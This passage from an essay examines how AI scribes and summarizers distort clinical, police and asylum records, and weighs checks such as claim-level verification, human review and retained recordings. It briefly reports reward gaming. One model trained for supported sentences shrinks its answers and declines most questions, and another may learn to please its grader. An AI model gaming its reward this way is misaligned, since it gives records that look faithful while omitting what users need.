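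All these methods need access to the model's word scores, which users of commercial chatbots usually don't have. Those users can only change the instructions. Doing so reduced certainty distortion and slowed drift in chains, but didn't stop either.

### Training a model to follow its source

Developers can also train a model on its own mistakes. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful words in summaries by four small models. GPT-4o marked errors in 30 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of chat messages. The researchers then trained the models to avoid the marked words. The most stable of their three methods applies a penalty of −log(1 − p) to each marked word, where p is the probability the model assigns to that word, so the penalty is largest for the errors the model is most confident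 in.

Llama's consistency score for these summaries rose from 4.58 to 4.75 on a five-point scale. GPT-4o also gave these scores, so Llama may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o rates highly, although a different automatic measure improved too.

In one conversation, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons, and Robert asks Pam to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. The method that scored highest for Llama produced a summary that correctly named Pam as the person providing it, but stated that she had already done so and that she wanted help with shopping, cooking and cleaning. Pam mentions those chores only to explain that she is short of time. The second summary also presents Robert's request as a completed action, as the clinical scribe did with the electrocardiogram.

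Rewarding a model for faithful sentences can make its answers shorter and more heavily copied. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that a checking program found supported. That share rose from 87 to 99 percent, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of copied text rose from 39 to 73 percent. When the researchers penalized copying, the model declined to answer 64.5 percent of the questions.

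They then rewarded only sentences that were supported, in the model's own words, and more informative than the question. Across four models, this typically cut the error rate among original, informative sentences by 38 percent without the other side effects. But for a record of testimony, copying is often desirable because it keeps the witness's odd words. The shrinking is more worrying, because a one-sentence record of an hour's interview could earn the full reward.

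### Leaving a blank

A form can also allow for missing information, so that a scribe doesn't have to call a patient "Gemzar" when it can't hear the name. But telling a model to report missing information is not enough. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) gave the same six models passages that lacked the answer, with instructions to reply "unknown" when the answer was missing. The models did so only 44 percent of the time, and a refined version of context-aware decoding raised this to 50 percent.

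It is safer to have ordinary software fill in the fields it can, and to have the model fill in only the others. According to Fox and colleagues' census of scribes, those connected to a patient's record often receive the name and sex this way. In the other fields, the form should distinguish "not discussed" from "inaudible". A clinician who sees that the answer about allergies was inaudible knows to ask again, but could take a blank to mean that the patient has none.

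Blanks take time to fill in, and people may fill them with what they expect. An officer completing an empty bracket for the description of a suspect's jacket could do the same, much like the people who "read" Bartlett's illegible notice.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

After a model writes a summary, another program can split it into single claims and look for each one in the source. Suppose a witness says, "I think the car was green. Two men got out, and one had a bag. I didn't see his face." The summary reads, "The witness saw two men get out of a green car. One carried a bag and wore a mask."

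| Claim in the summary | Basis in the source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two men got out of a car | "Two men got out" | Supported |
| The car was green | "I think the car was green" | Too certain |
| One man carried a bag | "one had a bag" | Supported |
| That man wore a mask | None | Unsupported |

The check finds the mask, a common reason for not seeing someone's face. But it has no row for the witness's statement about the face, because every row starts from something in the summary.

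Programs are now good at this kind of check. Fox and colleagues cite a study of hospital summaries in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2 percent of the statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to their census, shows that such checkers are much worse at finding omissions. The researchers made pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error, which was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

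Eight versions of an AI checker scored both notes in each pair. They gave the faulty note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of cases when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 percent. When a checker was given only one note, as it would be in practice, none of the eight could usefully detect omissions.

According to an explanation that Fox and colleagues adopt from earlier research, attention finds words by their keys, and a missing sentence has no key, so the question "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to look up.

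The remedy is to start the check from the transcript instead of the note. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then looks for each one in the note. The list alone provided only about a third of the improvement, and the rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact instead of one overall score. The researchers tested this procedure both as separate steps and as a single request covering all of them.

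| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged | Cost per note | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single request | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 | A score |

Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. Both methods almost always failed when the omitted fact still appeared under another heading, though such omissions do less harm. On notes from real scribes, the false alarm rate rose to 22 percent for the separate steps and 44 percent for the single request. Adjusting the threshold lowered the single request's rate to 5.2 percent, and it then caught 32.2 percent of the notes with omissions.

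The model's expectations can also affect the list of facts, because the model decides what belongs on it. This hardly mattered for medical consultations, where the procedure recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down in advance. But consultations have familiar categories, such as symptoms and medicines. In an asylum interview, the reason a guard let someone go may not fit a familiar category, so the model might leave it out of both the summary and the list.

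### Do people catch the errors?

Laws and product guidance mostly rely on a person to check the draft. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to correct each error adequately, and 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, epocrates reports. Yet 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

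Other results are much better. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognized notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Part of the contrast may be that misheard words are easier to notice, because they often make a sentence read wrong, while a language model's mistakes usually fit. Fox and colleagues report that published detection rates range from about 25 to 92 percent, depending on the task and on whether the reviewer had the source document, which Biro's physicians did not have.

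The evidence is mixed on whether human reviewers find omissions harder to catch than other errors. The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people may not share the AI checkers' particular weakness at spotting them. But *For the record* warns that omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to notice.

None of this shows what happens in an ordinary clinic. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that published studies of AI scribes measure time and workload, and don't show whether clinicians catch errors or even review the notes. In one pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 of 7,545 drafts. Their ratings can reflect only the errors they noticed. There is even less evidence on police officers. The Utah trial, in which obvious errors were planted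 in drafts, could show whether deputies were reading them, but not whether they would notice a plausible mistake.

Careful review also uses up the time that the software saves. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or 90 minutes for 20 patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that drafted messages may take longer to correct than to write from scratch. In one study that Raka and colleagues describe, trainee doctors saved the most time, at 94 minutes per eight hours of scheduled work compared with 13 for all users, but trainees are also the least experienced at spotting clinical mistakes.

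Reviewers may also overlook errors that they would make themselves. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and, by a strict standard, found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one note, the clinician had turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. A clinician who would make this change has little reason to object when a scribe makes it.

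### Letting the speaker correct the account

Only the speaker knows what they meant, and patients have already found errors in their records. But studies that count how many errors speakers catch in AI drafts are hard to find, and speakers will probably miss some. Reading a fluent account can change a speaker's memory, as the responsive chatbot changed the memories of people who had watched a robbery. An asylum seeker may need a translation to check the draft, and may not dare to contradict an official document.

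Whether a correction should replace the original statement depends on what the record is for. If a patient says "left knee" and later changes it to "right knee", the corrected note is better for treatment but no longer reports what the patient first said. A police or asylum file should therefore keep the original statement and add the correction with its date. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the software made a mistake or the speaker changed the account. Reading and correcting a draft also takes the speaker time, and sending drafts out creates more copies of private information.

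### Keeping the source

Every check described so far works better if the source still exists, and the simplest way to ensure that is to keep the recording, even where no law requires it. A system can also link each statement in a summary to a quotation and its place in the transcript, and make every new summary from the source rather than from an earlier summary.

| Safeguard | Privacy | Time | Storage |
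|---|---|---|---|
| Retained audio | Preserves voices and remarks about other people | An hour of speech takes about an hour to check | About 14 megabytes per hour, if compressed |
| Linked quotations | Preserve exact words but not voices | Seconds for each claim | Far less than 1 megabyte per hour of speech |
| New summaries from the source | Require someone to keep the source | The model must reread everything, and a person must check each version | Almost none beyond the source |

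At 32 kilobits per second, which is enough for clear speech, recordings of a million ten-minute consultations would take up about 2.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Privacy is a more serious problem than storage. A recording contains much that doesn't belong in the note, such as a remark about a neighbor's drinking, and patients may say less if they know the recording will be kept. Deleting recordings after a few months limits the damage from a leak, but some errors are discovered only much later, such as when people who grew up in care read their files as adults.

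Linked quotations make checking much faster, and ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words occur in the transcript. But an accurate quotation can seem to support a false statement. In the consultation about the splint, the clinician said "thumb spica" but took it back in the same sentence, which a quotation of those two words alone would not show. A link should therefore open the surrounding passage, and preferably the audio, since a speech recognizer may have added words that nobody said. Links can't show what a summary left out. Readers may also like summaries with linked quotations less. Pham and colleagues cite research on AI search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and lower perceived usefulness.

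Making each summary from the original source, rather than from the previous summary, prevents losses from accumulating. If each summary keeps 90 percent of the facts in the text it summarizes, the fifth in a chain keeps about 59 percent of the original facts, while a fifth summary made directly from the source keeps 90 percent. But the model then has to reread the whole source, such as a 50-page interview, for every summary.

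Comparing separate summaries of the same source can also reveal errors, as comparing repeated transcripts revealed text that Whisper had invented. A detail that appears in only one summary is worth checking. But an error that comes from a strong expectation is likely to appear in every summary, so comparing them would not reveal it.
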